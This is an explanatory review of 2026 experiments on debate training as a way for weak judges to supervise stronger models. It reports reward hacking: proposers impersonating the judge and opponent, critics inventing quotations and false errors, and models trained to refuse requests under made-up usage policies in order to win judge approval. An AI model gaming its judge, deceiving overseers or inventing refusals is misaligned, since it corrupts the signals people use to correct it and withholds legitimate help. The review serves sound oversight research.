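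The prover also didn't choose the answer under debate, which could come from an untrained model or from the list of options. As with assigned sides, even a successful run would have needed a separate test of the model's own answers.

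## The Google DeepMind experiment of August 2026

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a larger experiment with the same basic set-up as the MATS experiment. The MATS proposers had improved while their weak judge got worse, but this time the judge did not get worse. The debate-trained model's first answers became more accurate than those of a model trained by the same judge without a critic. They stayed accurate for the rest of the run, while the other model's first answers became less accurate.

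This is the strongest evidence so far that debate training can improve a model's first answers. However, the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. The team reports no baseline at the lower rate, so some of the stability may have come from slower training.

### How the training worked

The trained model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had already been fine-tuned with supervised learning. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The questions were proprietary maths problems similar to those in the AIME competition, and the team kept half of them for validation.

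Working alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation questions. The model started slightly below that and overtook the judge after a little training. At its best, the debate-trained model was about eight percentage points ahead, so even then the judge was only slightly weaker than the model it supervised.

One model wrote both the solutions and the critiques, and the judge decided whether the solution's final answer was right. The team sampled eight verdicts per solution and averaged them, so a solution judged right in six of the eight earned 0.75 and its critique earned 0.25. Using a single verdict would have made the rewards much noisier, since each would have been either 0 or 1.

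The team limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and the penalty for going over grew with the number of extra words. The critic's private reasoning had no word limit.

For each question, the training program randomly picked one turn to train on, either the solution or the critique. If it picked the solution, the model wrote several solutions and a critique of each, and learned from the solutions' rewards. If it picked the critique, the model wrote one solution and several critiques of it, and learned from the critiques' rewards. About half of each batch therefore trained the model to solve problems, compared with the whole batch in the baseline.

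The team used the answer key only to measure accuracy, except in the RLVR run that served as the upper reference.

### A two-point gain at the peak

These are the peak accuracies on the validation questions:

| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy | Bottom of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF, no critic | 3 | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| RLVR | 1 | 77.30% | 75.85% |

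The share of the gap that debate recovered is

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

This percentage is sensitive to small errors because the end points are so close together. The upper reference comes from a single run, and if its true peak were 75.85%, the same two-point gain would close 66% of the gap. If debate's true peak were at the bottom of its interval, the figure would be only 23%.

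From the same data, Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's. They warn that this is overconfident because a model's repeated answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of answers to different questions. If the effective number of answers were a quarter of the actual number, the probability would be about 93%.

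The way the team chose the peaks may also favour debate. For each run, they reported the accuracy in the short stretch of training with the best validation result, so the figure includes any luck that made that stretch the best. The published intervals imply roughly 1,600 answers in each debate run's best stretch and 3,200 in each baseline run's. With 1,600 answers, chance alone typically moves the accuracy by about a point, so picking the best of many similar stretches could easily add a point. Chance had less opportunity to raise the baseline's reported accuracy, because the baseline had larger samples and spent less time near its peak.

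Part of the two-point gain could therefore come from the selection. The averaged training curves, which don't depend on choosing a peak for each run, also show debate reaching higher accuracy.

Three of the four debate runs had different word limits and the fourth had a different critic prompt, whereas the three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds. The team pooled the debate runs because they behaved similarly. That similarity suggests the result doesn't depend on one exact setting, but the team didn't repeat any single debate set-up.

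Kenton and colleagues consider the two points less important than the fact that debate kept its accuracy. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there. A method whose accuracy rises to 73% and then declines may leave the developer with a much worse model than its peak suggests.

The 45% figure compares each method at its most accurate point in training, which a developer could find only with an answer key. If a developer instead trained to the end, debate's advantage would be larger than two points, because the baseline had declined by then and debate had not.

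### How the judge's quality was measured

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Kenton and colleagues used in place of plain accuracy, can reveal that a proposer has learned to fool the judge even while the judge's accuracy looks respectable. Let *R*₊ and *R*₋ be the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and *W*₊ and *W*₋ the same for wrong answers. The square root contains the total numbers of right, wrong, accepted and rejected answers:

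$$\text{MCC}=\frac{R_{+}W_{-}-R_{-}W_{+}}{\sqrt{\text{right}\times\text{wrong}\times\text{accepted}\times\text{rejected}}}$$

Here is an example with made-up numbers, in which 73 of 100 answers are right:

| | Careful judge | Fooled judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 66 of 73 | 71 of 73 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 9 of 27 | 22 of 27 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 76% |
| MCC | 0.59 | 0.27 |

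The fooled judge accepts four-fifths of the wrong answers. Its accuracy drops by only eight points because few of the answers are wrong, but its MCC falls by more than half.

The coefficient is closely related to the gap in acceptance rates that drove learning in the MATS runs. With the same symbols (*a*ᵣ and *a*𝓌 for the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers, *p* for the share of right answers and *q* for the share the judge accepts),

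$$\text{MCC}=(a_r-a_w)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

The MCC is zero when the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A falling MCC therefore suggests that the judge's verdicts are becoming a less reliable training signal. The exact effect on the training updates is unknown because Google DeepMind has not published its training algorithm.

In the baseline, the MCC fell steadily while the reward kept rising. Under debate, the reward rose less and the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy levelled off around 40% of the way through training and did not fall afterwards. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a more reliable judge let the model keep learning maths for longer before persuasion became the easier way to earn reward, but they say they don't know the exact mechanism.

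The researchers also tried two ways of protecting the judge without a critic. Both did worse than the single-player baseline, so the baseline was not especially easy to beat. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. When the model had to break its solution into short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell sharply.

### What the models learned to write

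Without a critic, the proposer learned to write the other characters' parts itself. One printed example is a competition question about a boss who adds nine letters to a pile, in order, during the day, and a secretary who always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters.

The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. The order then depends only on which of the first seven letters are left, which gives 2⁷ = 128 orders. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type some of the older letters before it arrives. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and summing over all choices of those letters gives 704.

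After reaching 128, the proposer wrote approving comments in the names of Bob and the judge, added "Easy win", and repeated several times that it was "to be rewarded". The real judge retraced the argument, missed the same possibilities and accepted the answer.

This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The proposer's prompt may have encouraged the impersonation, since it contained a warning about an opponent named Bob even though the baseline had no opponent.

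Such tricks may spread easily from one question to another. When the team trained on only a fifth of the questions, RLVR's gains carried over much less well to new questions, but the ability to win the judge's approval declined less. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weakness in the judge may be the same for every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, even a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could make a model's answers to many others worse.

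When trained with a critic, the proposer did not learn the impersonation. It still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critic often found real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled about wording, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones.

In one debate about logarithms, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself. The judge checked the algebra and dismissed the objection. With a limit of 150 words, critics became more aggressive and sometimes won most of the debates, but the proposer's accuracy did not fall.

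Irving and colleagues had worried that self-play might cycle without making progress. To check, Kenton and colleagues matched proposers and critics from slightly different points in training. The proposer improved until about 40% of the way through training and the critic until about 25%, with no clear cycling. However, each model met opponents from only 5% of the run earlier or later, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

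### A weaker judge benefits from a rebuttal

Next, the team weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The judge was then unlikely to solve the problems itself, so it had to depend more on what the debaters wrote.

Under this judge, accuracy held up worst with no critic, better with one critique, and best when the proposer could also write a rebuttal. The rebuttal runs nearly matched the accuracy of ordinary debate under the normal judge, even though only about a third of each batch trained the first answer and the rest trained critiques and rebuttals. Preliminary runs under the normal judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal.

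In one of these debates, the critic raised no specific objection and only urged the judge to examine a derivative in the solution. The proposer replied that the derivative was standard and correct, and the judge accepted the answer, which was right.

Many of the exchanges were less civil. When there was one critique and no rebuttal, critics invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. When rebuttals were allowed, proposers answered in capitals and accused the critic of misconduct, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the maths. The team calls the improvement a "tentative positive update" on longer debates, but admits it had hoped for better behaviour in the later turns.

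With a rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's but fell at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how quickly a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found something similar in an experiment that didn't involve debate. They trained small judges to imitate a much larger one, gpt-oss-120b. Some reasoned before giving a score and others scored immediately. On a fixed set of answers, the two kinds differed only modestly in their agreement with the larger judge. But when the judges were used to train other models, the models trained with immediate-scoring judges soon got higher scores from those judges and lower scores from the larger one. Models trained with reasoning judges did well, at least by the larger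 judge's scores. Testing a judge on fixed answers can therefore fail to show how it will behave when a model is trained to get high scores from it.

### Players told to mislead

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Early in training, it followed this instruction, though not always skilfully, and one attempt included the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

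Another question asked for the smallest whole number whose square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different when rounded down. The proposer found no solution in its working, then answered 1,024 without explanation. The judge rejected this answer, which was wrong because the seventh and eighth roots of 1,024 both round down to 2. The correct answer is 4,096.

As training went on, the proposer stopped following the instruction and solved the problems properly. Its accuracy started much lower than usual but reached a similar peak.

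The proposer recovered with or without an opponent, although the paper's heading for these runs credits debate training with overriding the instruction. The judge favoured right answers often enough that the proposer got less reward when it obeyed the instruction, so it stopped obeying. Debate made a difference after the recovery, when the baseline went on to exploit the judge as before and the debate runs were again more stable.

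With the weakened judge, the team also told the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic invented errors throughout training, and the judge often accepted them. Even so, the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate with that judge. As in the MATS runs, the first answers could improve despite a dishonest critic and poor verdicts.

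In most runs, the critic's prompt called it an "Honest Broker" and told it to put truth ahead of winning and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic whose prompt asked for the strongest case against the solution. Training thus overrode the proposer's instruction to lie and the critic's instruction to be honest, as the model came to do what earned reward in each role.

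This limits what we can infer about honesty from the proposer's recovery. The proposer gave honest answers in a setting where correct answers usually won. Lying in response to a prompt is also easy to unlearn, because only the instruction makes the model lie. Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild and leave tests of models that have learned to deceive for later work.

### Would a slower baseline have held up too?

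The team lowered the learning rate for debate because training two players at once needed more stability. This made each update about a quarter of the usual size, and only half of each batch trained first answers. So a debate step trained the proposer's solutions roughly an eighth as much as a baseline step did, though the true ratio depends on details of the algorithm.

This matters because reward hacking takes time to develop. If debate only slowed training down, a debate run at its end might resemble a baseline run an eighth of the way through, before most of the decline. Debate runs showed no impersonation late in training, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because the baseline's 90% rate was measured later, at 30% of training.

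Several other findings suggest that the critic did contribute:

- Debate's accuracy levelled off well before the end, and the two players had largely stopped improving against each other. A run that was only slow would more likely still have been climbing.
- Debate reached a higher peak. A slower baseline might be expected to pass through roughly the same peak as a faster one, only later. But a lower learning rate can sometimes improve the peak as well, and two points is a small difference.
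- With the weakened judge, debate with one critique deteriorated more than debate with a rebuttal. Both presumably used the lower rate, so the rate alone doesn't explain the difference.

None of these replaces a single-player control run at a quarter of the normal learning rate, which the paper does not report. Its three baseline runs used the normal rate. A control run at the lower rate, with half as many solutions per step and enough steps to reach its own peak, would show how much of debate's stability came from slower training. The runs with an untrained critic, which did no better than the baseline, might help answer this, but the paper does not give their learning rate.

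The critic probably helped keep accuracy stable, but it is impossible to say how much. This matters in practice because, according to Kenton and colleagues, debate needs more training steps to reach its peak and makes the software more complicated. If lowering the learning rate gave most of the same protection, a developer could get it far more easily that way.

### What the experiment leaves out

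The accuracy figures are for first answers written under the debate prompt, with its warnings about a judge and an opponent. The baseline seems to have used the same wording, so the comparison is fair in this respect. But the team did not test the trained model with an ordinary prompt. That test would be natural to add, since Kenton and colleagues intend to keep only the first answer at deployment, and it would need no further training.

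The experiment also scored only the final answer. A proposer could get full marks for a correct number reached by bad reasoning, as it could under RLVR. This may also have made the judge's job harder, because a judge that found a flaw in the reasoning still had to work out whether the final answer was right, which could mean solving the whole problem instead of checking the one disputed point. An experiment that also scored the reasoning might therefore suit debate better.

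The word limits are a more serious concern. In preliminary runs without word limits, accuracy collapsed after critiques had grown much longer and the critic was winning on almost every question. The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before deciding what to attack, while the proposer has to prepare for every attack. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

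A 150-word limit prevented the collapse, but it also leaves little room to explain a subtle error. On maths problems, the team could check that accuracy held up under this limit. In a field without an answer key, a developer would see the critic winning almost every debate but couldn't easily tell whether it was fooling the judge or the solutions were bad. The debate runs never trained on the answer key, but the team had it available while working out the rules that kept training stable. A developer would need to show that those rules also work where there is no key.

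All the questions were competition maths, and both the questions and the training algorithm are proprietary, so other researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly. In their post about the results, Kenton and colleagues say they hope that accurate rewards on "fuzzy" tasks, which a program can't fully check, will prevent models that earn reward by cheating on some tasks from becoming more willing to cheat on others. The maths runs measured how far the proposer exploited its judge, but not whether this exploitation spread to other behaviour.

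The judge study by Liu and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about treating a stronger, held-out judge's verdicts as the truth on such tasks. The models that scored well with gpt-oss-120b had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and declare the refusal appropriate. One of them, an eight-billion-parameter model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

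The study's small judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b, which may explain why tricks that worked on them also worked on it. But the tricks also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not involved in the training. A stronger judge could therefore give a debate-trained model rising scores on fuzzy tasks while its answers were getting worse.

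## Does the critic need to be trained? Conflicting results from 2026

Google DeepMind and the MATS team both trained the critic along with the proposer, so their results don't show whether the critic needs to be trained. The critic may have to keep learning to expose each new trick the proposer picks up, or the judge may only need to read a competent critique, which an ordinary prompted model could write.

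A fixed critic is simpler to run than a trained one, and it can't learn to fool the judge as the MATS critics did. In 2026, one group found that a fixed critic helped about as much as a trained one, while another found that a fixed critic didn't help at all.

### Selecting solutions instead of training

Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment published *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* in 2026. They had a model write many solutions and critiques, then used best-of-n selection, which changes no weights, to estimate how training would change the model.

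For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The main judge, a weaker open model called Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The score was its probability of answering "yes".

The 28 questions came from three sources: LiveCodeBench (programming problems), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids) and miniF2F-Lean (maths proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them). The team picked questions that Sonnet got right between 5% and 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement. A full tree cost about $500 per question, twice as much as a MATS training run, but used a much more capable model.

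Best-of-n selection draws *n* answers at random from a pool of *N*, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the judge ranks the answers from 1 (lowest) to *N* (highest), the procedure picks the answer with rank *r* with probability

$$P(r)=\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above *r*, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. Here is an example with four answers, two of them right, and *n* = 3:

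| Rank | Chance of selection | Order without a critique | Order after a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1/64 | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | 7/64 | right | wrong |
| 3 | 19/64 | right | right |
| 4 (highest) | 37/64 | wrong | right |
| Accuracy | | 26/64 (41%) | 56/64 (88%) |

A random pick would be right half the time. Without a critique, the judge prefers a convincing wrong answer, so selection lowers accuracy, which would approach zero with more draws. When a critique shows that this answer is wrong, the same amount of selection raises accuracy to 88%.

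The team optimised the critic by applying the formula to each solution's critiques with the ranking reversed, which favours critiques that leave the judge least convinced. A solution's score is its average over the critiques, weighted by their chances of selection. With an unoptimised critic, all 50 critiques count equally.

A stronger critic can change the proposer's accuracy only by changing how the solutions are ranked. If it lowers every score by the same amount, the procedure picks the same solutions as before.

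### Adding a critic and optimising it

On the programming problems, optimising the proposer against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On the ARC puzzles, the same optimisation improved accuracy by about 20 points. Adding an unoptimised critic generally raised accuracy, and it reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and Lean proofs. A rebuttal helped on the programming problems and ARC puzzles.

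More debate also means more text, so Arcadia Alignment ran a control in which the proposer could think for as many tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on programming and ARC.

Lean was the exception, as the extra thinking did better than debate there. Adding a rebuttal lowered accuracy but raised the proposer's win rate. The team suspects that these proofs depend mostly on long chains of reasoning. The judge also could not run the proof checker, which may have made a broken proof easy to defend.

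Optimising either the critic or the rebuttal made no detectable difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. Results were similar with other debaters and judges, and on 30 questions chosen more randomly. But the main programming results come from ten questions, and estimates become noisier as selection concentrates on a few critiques. The team says it can't tell from its results whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

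Results also differed between questions, which the average does not show. A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming questions, usually because it found an input on which the program failed. On another question, even the strongest critic found no such input, and optimising the critic made the proposer less accurate.

One of the helpful cases is less reassuring than it looks. In this problem, a walker starts at the centre of a tree with *N* arms of *M* points each and moves at random. The program must calculate the average number of steps the walker needs to visit every point. Sonnet used the formula *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which it had checked against only one example.

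A weak critique worked through a case with two arms of one point each, calculated 6 steps and concluded that the formula matched. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A strong critique used the same case, calculated 4 steps and concluded that the formula was wrong. The judge's estimate fell to zero.

The correct answer is 5. The walker reaches one point in a single step, and each two-step trip back through the centre then has an even chance of reaching the other, which adds four steps on average. The strong critique was right that the formula fails but gave the wrong figure, and the judge apparently didn't notice. The selected critique therefore led the judge to the correct verdict through faulty arithmetic, and a judge that misses such errors could also reject a correct program.

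A follow-up comment on the post suggests another reason why optimisation added so little. Extra critiques can help by averaging out noise in the judge's scores or by providing a harsher attack. Averaging had a large effect, but choosing the harshest critique added very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

### A frozen critic at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that training the critic with the proposer is "essential". They base this on preliminary debate experiments with frozen critics, where the results were similar to single-player RLAIF or worse.

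That is a strong conclusion to draw from a result the paper reports in half a sentence, without figures. The critic and proposer shared weights in the main runs, so freezing the critic also removed the proposer's training in finding faults, and that alone could have lowered accuracy.

Work on other kinds of critic gives their view some support. When Wu and colleagues trained a program-writing model against a static critic, its first attempts levelled off at 92.1% correct, against 93.3% when the critic was trained too. The static critic kept proposing slight variations of earlier tests, and the program-writing model learned to avoid them by writing simpler or shorter programs instead of fixing its bugs, much as their biography writer had made fewer claims. However, an external tool checked the critic's tests, so training could not teach this critic to win with false objections.

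*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) gives a more general reason why a fixed critic might stop being useful. As a model learns, it stops making the mistakes that the critic is good at finding, and it can use advice that was once too difficult. The method therefore alternates between training the critic to write critiques that lead to better revisions and training the model to prefer those revisions. This critic is a helper, so the argument shows why critics may need to adapt, but not that they need to be opponents.

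Google DeepMind also tested what limits a critic. In the main runs the critic's reward had stopped rising early, and the team wanted to know whether it could do better. They kept the model writing the solutions frozen and trained only the critic, using the answer key in two ways:

- When the critic earned reward for judging the solution correctly itself, it learned to do so reasonably well.
- When it earned reward for getting the frozen judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

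The critic could learn to recognise a wrong answer but had trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts may be too inconsistent to learn from, or too hard to change. The critic's task was also harder than in ordinary debate, because it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

### When a weak judge gains from a critique

Elasky's team studied the judge's side of this problem in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026. They paired strong debaters with weaker judges on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and measured how well the judge labelled the proposer's answers. The critic was not trained. It was another copy of the proposer's model and could agree or disagree with the solution.

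They scored judges by macro-F1. For each class of answer, right and wrong, F1 combines precision *P* (how many of the answers given that label deserve it) with recall *R* (how many of the answers in the class the judge finds):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. If 61% of answers are right, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 61% but a macro-F1 of only 0.38.

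In a June update to their online post, Elasky and colleagues added maths. These are the macro-F1 scores of a judge that read only the solution, as in single-player RLAIF, and of a judge that also read one critique:

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | With one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 |
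| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The critique clearly helped in four of the eight rows. The team counts five successes because it compares debate with consultancy, in which a consultant keeps defending the solution. In the gpt-oss maths run, that defence made the judge perform worse, so debate beat consultancy but did not beat a judge who read only the solution. The solution-only judge is the more relevant baseline for debate training.

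In the May paper, debate helped when two conditions held: the critic was better than the solution-only judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairings met neither condition. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict from the solution alone, it had done its own checking 67% of the time. With a critique to read, it did so 16% of the time and mostly summarised the critique instead.

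Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these two conditions from each other, or from general capability. The June results also cast some doubt on how much checking the successful judges did. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics are more often wrong on hard questions, which explains some of the difference, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that their judges were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's opinion.

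Deferring to the critic works well while the critic is trying to be accurate. A commenter objected that this makes the critic part of a "scaffolded grader" rather than an opponent, and the team agreed that its version of debate isn't adversarial. A judge that defers to a critic trying to be accurate may well also defer to one that has learned to attack every solution, as in the MATS runs.

In reply to the same commenter, the team also reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. It is directly related to the gap in acceptance rates that gives the proposer its training signal. With *a*ᵣ and *a*𝓌 again standing for the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers,

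$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{a_r+(1-a_w)}{2}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{a_r-a_w}{2}$$

On code, the larger Qwen judge's balanced accuracy was 14.3 points higher with debate than with consultancy, so the gap between its acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers was nearly 29 points wider. A proposer trained on those verdicts should learn faster, at least at first. But the experiment didn't include any training, and the gap might shrink as a proposer learned to exploit the judge.

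### What could explain the disagreement

The Arcadia Alignment and Google DeepMind results may conflict because the critics differed in how capable they were relative to their judges. Sonnet 4.6 was much more capable than its main judge, so even without training it could give the judge new information. The Google DeepMind model started out slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems. If the frozen critic was about as capable as that model, it could give the judge little new information, and only a critic that improved with training could have helped. This is a guess, since solving problems and judging solutions are different skills.

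The critics' instructions may also have mattered. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede. A frozen critic with Google DeepMind's "Honest Broker" prompt would keep conceding as the trained critic did at first. Each mistaken concession would give the judge another reason to accept a wrong answer.

Selection also can't reproduce everything that happens in training, because it treats each question separately. A model in training can learn a trick on one question and use it on all the others, as the Google DeepMind baseline did when it learned to impersonate the judge. A fixed critic might never point out such a trick, whereas training encourages a critic to do so, because the critic loses reward each time the trick succeeds. Arcadia Alignment calls this an important limitation of its method.

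Best-of-20 selection also applies less optimisation than reinforcement learning. Suppose a model uses a trick in one answer out of a thousand. Even if the judge always prefers that answer, best-of-20 selection will pick it only about 2% of the time, because the trick usually won't be among the 20 draws. Reinforcement learning can make the trick part of almost every answer. The Arcadia team suggests that optimising the critic might start to matter only after the proposer has learned to exploit a fixed critic.

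Finally, an unoptimised critic in the Arcadia tree is an average of 50 critiques, while each solution in Google DeepMind's main runs received only one. A reward based on one critique is much noisier, but the noise should largely average out over many training steps, so it would probably slow learning without removing the critic's benefit altogether.

These differences make it plausible that a strong fixed critic is enough early in training but becomes less useful as the proposer adapts. Neither experiment tests this directly, because Arcadia Alignment did no training and Google DeepMind's frozen-critic runs were preliminary.

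### Opponents, partners and wrong verdicts in theory

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) is a theoretical study of what kind of opponent helps a proposer learn when the debaters must infer from the verdicts how the judge decides.

In the paper's model, questions arrive one at a time, and each has two possible answers. The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might be using, but not which one it uses. They see the judge's verdicts but never the true answers. The true answer always has some line of argument that no reply can defeat. Unless stated otherwise, the judge applies its rule without error.

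One example repeats a single question. The proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. If it chooses the good argument, the judge returns the true answer whatever the opponent replies. If it chooses the bad one, the verdict depends on the opponent's reply.

Suppose the opponent always gives in. A quarter of the time, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. It then wins every round, so it never switches to the right answer. If the opponent instead always argues for the other answer, every wrong answer loses, and the proposer loses an average of 1.5 rounds before finding the right combination of answer and argument.

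An opponent that aims only to limit its losses in the worst case has no reason to prefer the better strategy. In the worst case, it faces an unbeatable argument in every round and always loses, so all strategies look equally good. The paper therefore proposes minimising regret, which for the opponent means counting only losses in rounds it could have won. The proposer's regret is simply its number of losses. The proposer's wrong answers *M* can then never exceed the two regrets added together:

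$$M\le R_{\text{proposer}}+R_{\text{opponent}}$$

The successful opponent in this example follows a fixed rule, without training. It helps the proposer by refuting every claim that can be refuted. In a more realistic debate, the opponent may need training to find refutations.

The paper also argues that cooperating debaters can learn where opposed ones fail. In its example, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters with the best possible worst-case regret can be wrong half the time. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the mistakes all come from a proposer that keeps guessing at random on a repeated question, even though every verdict reveals the truth. Random guessing still achieves the best worst-case regret because a different series of questions would make any proposer lose half its rounds. A proposer that remembered the first verdict would have the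 same worst-case regret and make at most one mistake, even against an opponent.

Cooperation also requires both debaters to aim for the right answer. A developer who needs debate for oversight can't assume that they do, and can't directly reward it without an answer key.

The results on wrong verdicts are more worrying. In another example, the true answer is the same for every question, and three of the four pairs of arguments lead the judge to it. Cooperating debaters can argue at random and answer with the majority of past verdicts, and they will average fewer than nine mistakes however long they play. But if a random third of all verdicts are forced to be wrong, the chance of a true verdict falls to ⅔ × ¾ = ½, so the verdicts carry no information about the true answer and half the debaters' answers are wrong.

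More generally, the paper shows that if the best cooperating debaters would make at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, then for some problems *k* wrong verdicts can cause mistakes in proportion to *k* × *d*. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers themselves, each wrong answer it sees adds only about one mistake in the long run. In the paper's construction with *d* = 10, 100 wrong verdicts in 4,000 rounds can cause about 1,000 wrong answers.

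That figure assumes the wrong verdicts occur where they do the most harm. They apparently did not in the MATS runs, since the proposers improved despite a great many wrong verdicts. Unlike a fixed critic, a critic trained to win can search for the judge's most damaging errors. Training could therefore bring the verdicts closer to the theory's worst case, even if it also teaches the critic to find real mistakes.

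## Experiments that could isolate honesty in unchallenged answers

A debate-trained model can become more accurate in two ways. It may learn to solve more problems, or it may more often give the answer it has already worked out. The difference matters little to a developer who only wants maths problems solved. But a habit of reporting what it believes might help the model on questions that nobody can check, where practice at algebra probably won't help much.

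No experiment so far has isolated honesty in unchallenged answers. Researchers could do so with existing models and training methods if they measured what the model knows as well as how often it answers correctly.

### Knowing an answer and giving it

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and gives the known answer in a share *h* of those cases. When it doesn't know, it guesses, and a share *g* of its guesses are right. Its accuracy is then

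$$A=kh+(1-k)g$$

Burns and colleagues use "honesty" to mean reporting what one believes, which is what *h* measures here. Buhl and colleagues count every correct answer as honest, so their definition corresponds to *A* as a whole.

In this made-up example, 10% of guesses are right:

| | Answers known (*k*) | Known answers reported (*h*) | Accuracy (*A*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 90% | 66.0% |
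| After learning more maths | 78% | 90% | 72.4% |
| After becoming more honest | 70% | 99% | 72.3% |

The two models are almost equally accurate, but the one that learned more maths still misreports one in ten of the answers it knows, while the one that became more honest misreports one in a hundred.

At the top row's values, each extra point of knowledge adds 0.8 points of accuracy (*h* − *g*), and each extra point of honesty adds 0.7 (*k*). If the same figures applied to the Google DeepMind experiment, debate's two-point lead could come from about 2.6 points more knowledge or 3 points more honesty. Accuracy could even rise by two points while honesty fell, for example if knowledge rose from 70% to 80% and truthful reporting fell from 90% to 82.5%.

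On competition maths, most of the gain probably comes from skill. Little would lead an ordinary model to misreport its answer to a problem it has solved, so *h* probably starts near 100% and can't rise much.

Reward hacking makes the distinction harder to draw. A model that focuses on persuading the judge may never work out the right answer, even though it could have. This is a failure to try, not dishonesty in the usual sense, so experimenters should count these cases separately from those in which the model found the right answer and gave another.

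### Finding out what the model knows

The experimenters first need a list of questions whose answers the model knows. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem when they built an honesty test for language models in *The MASK Benchmark*. They define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt encourages it to lie. They ask about each fact three times in neutral terms and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief.

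For maths problems, experimenters could ask each question 16 times under a neutral prompt, with plenty of room for private reasoning, and count the answer as known if at least 12 attempts are right. The threshold is arbitrary, so they should set it before seeing any results. They would repeat the procedure after training, then compare truthful reporting before and after on the questions that met the threshold both times.

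However, the model's answer to a neutral question also goes unchallenged. A model that misreports whenever nobody is checking would misreport here too, and the experimenters would wrongly conclude that it didn't know the answer.

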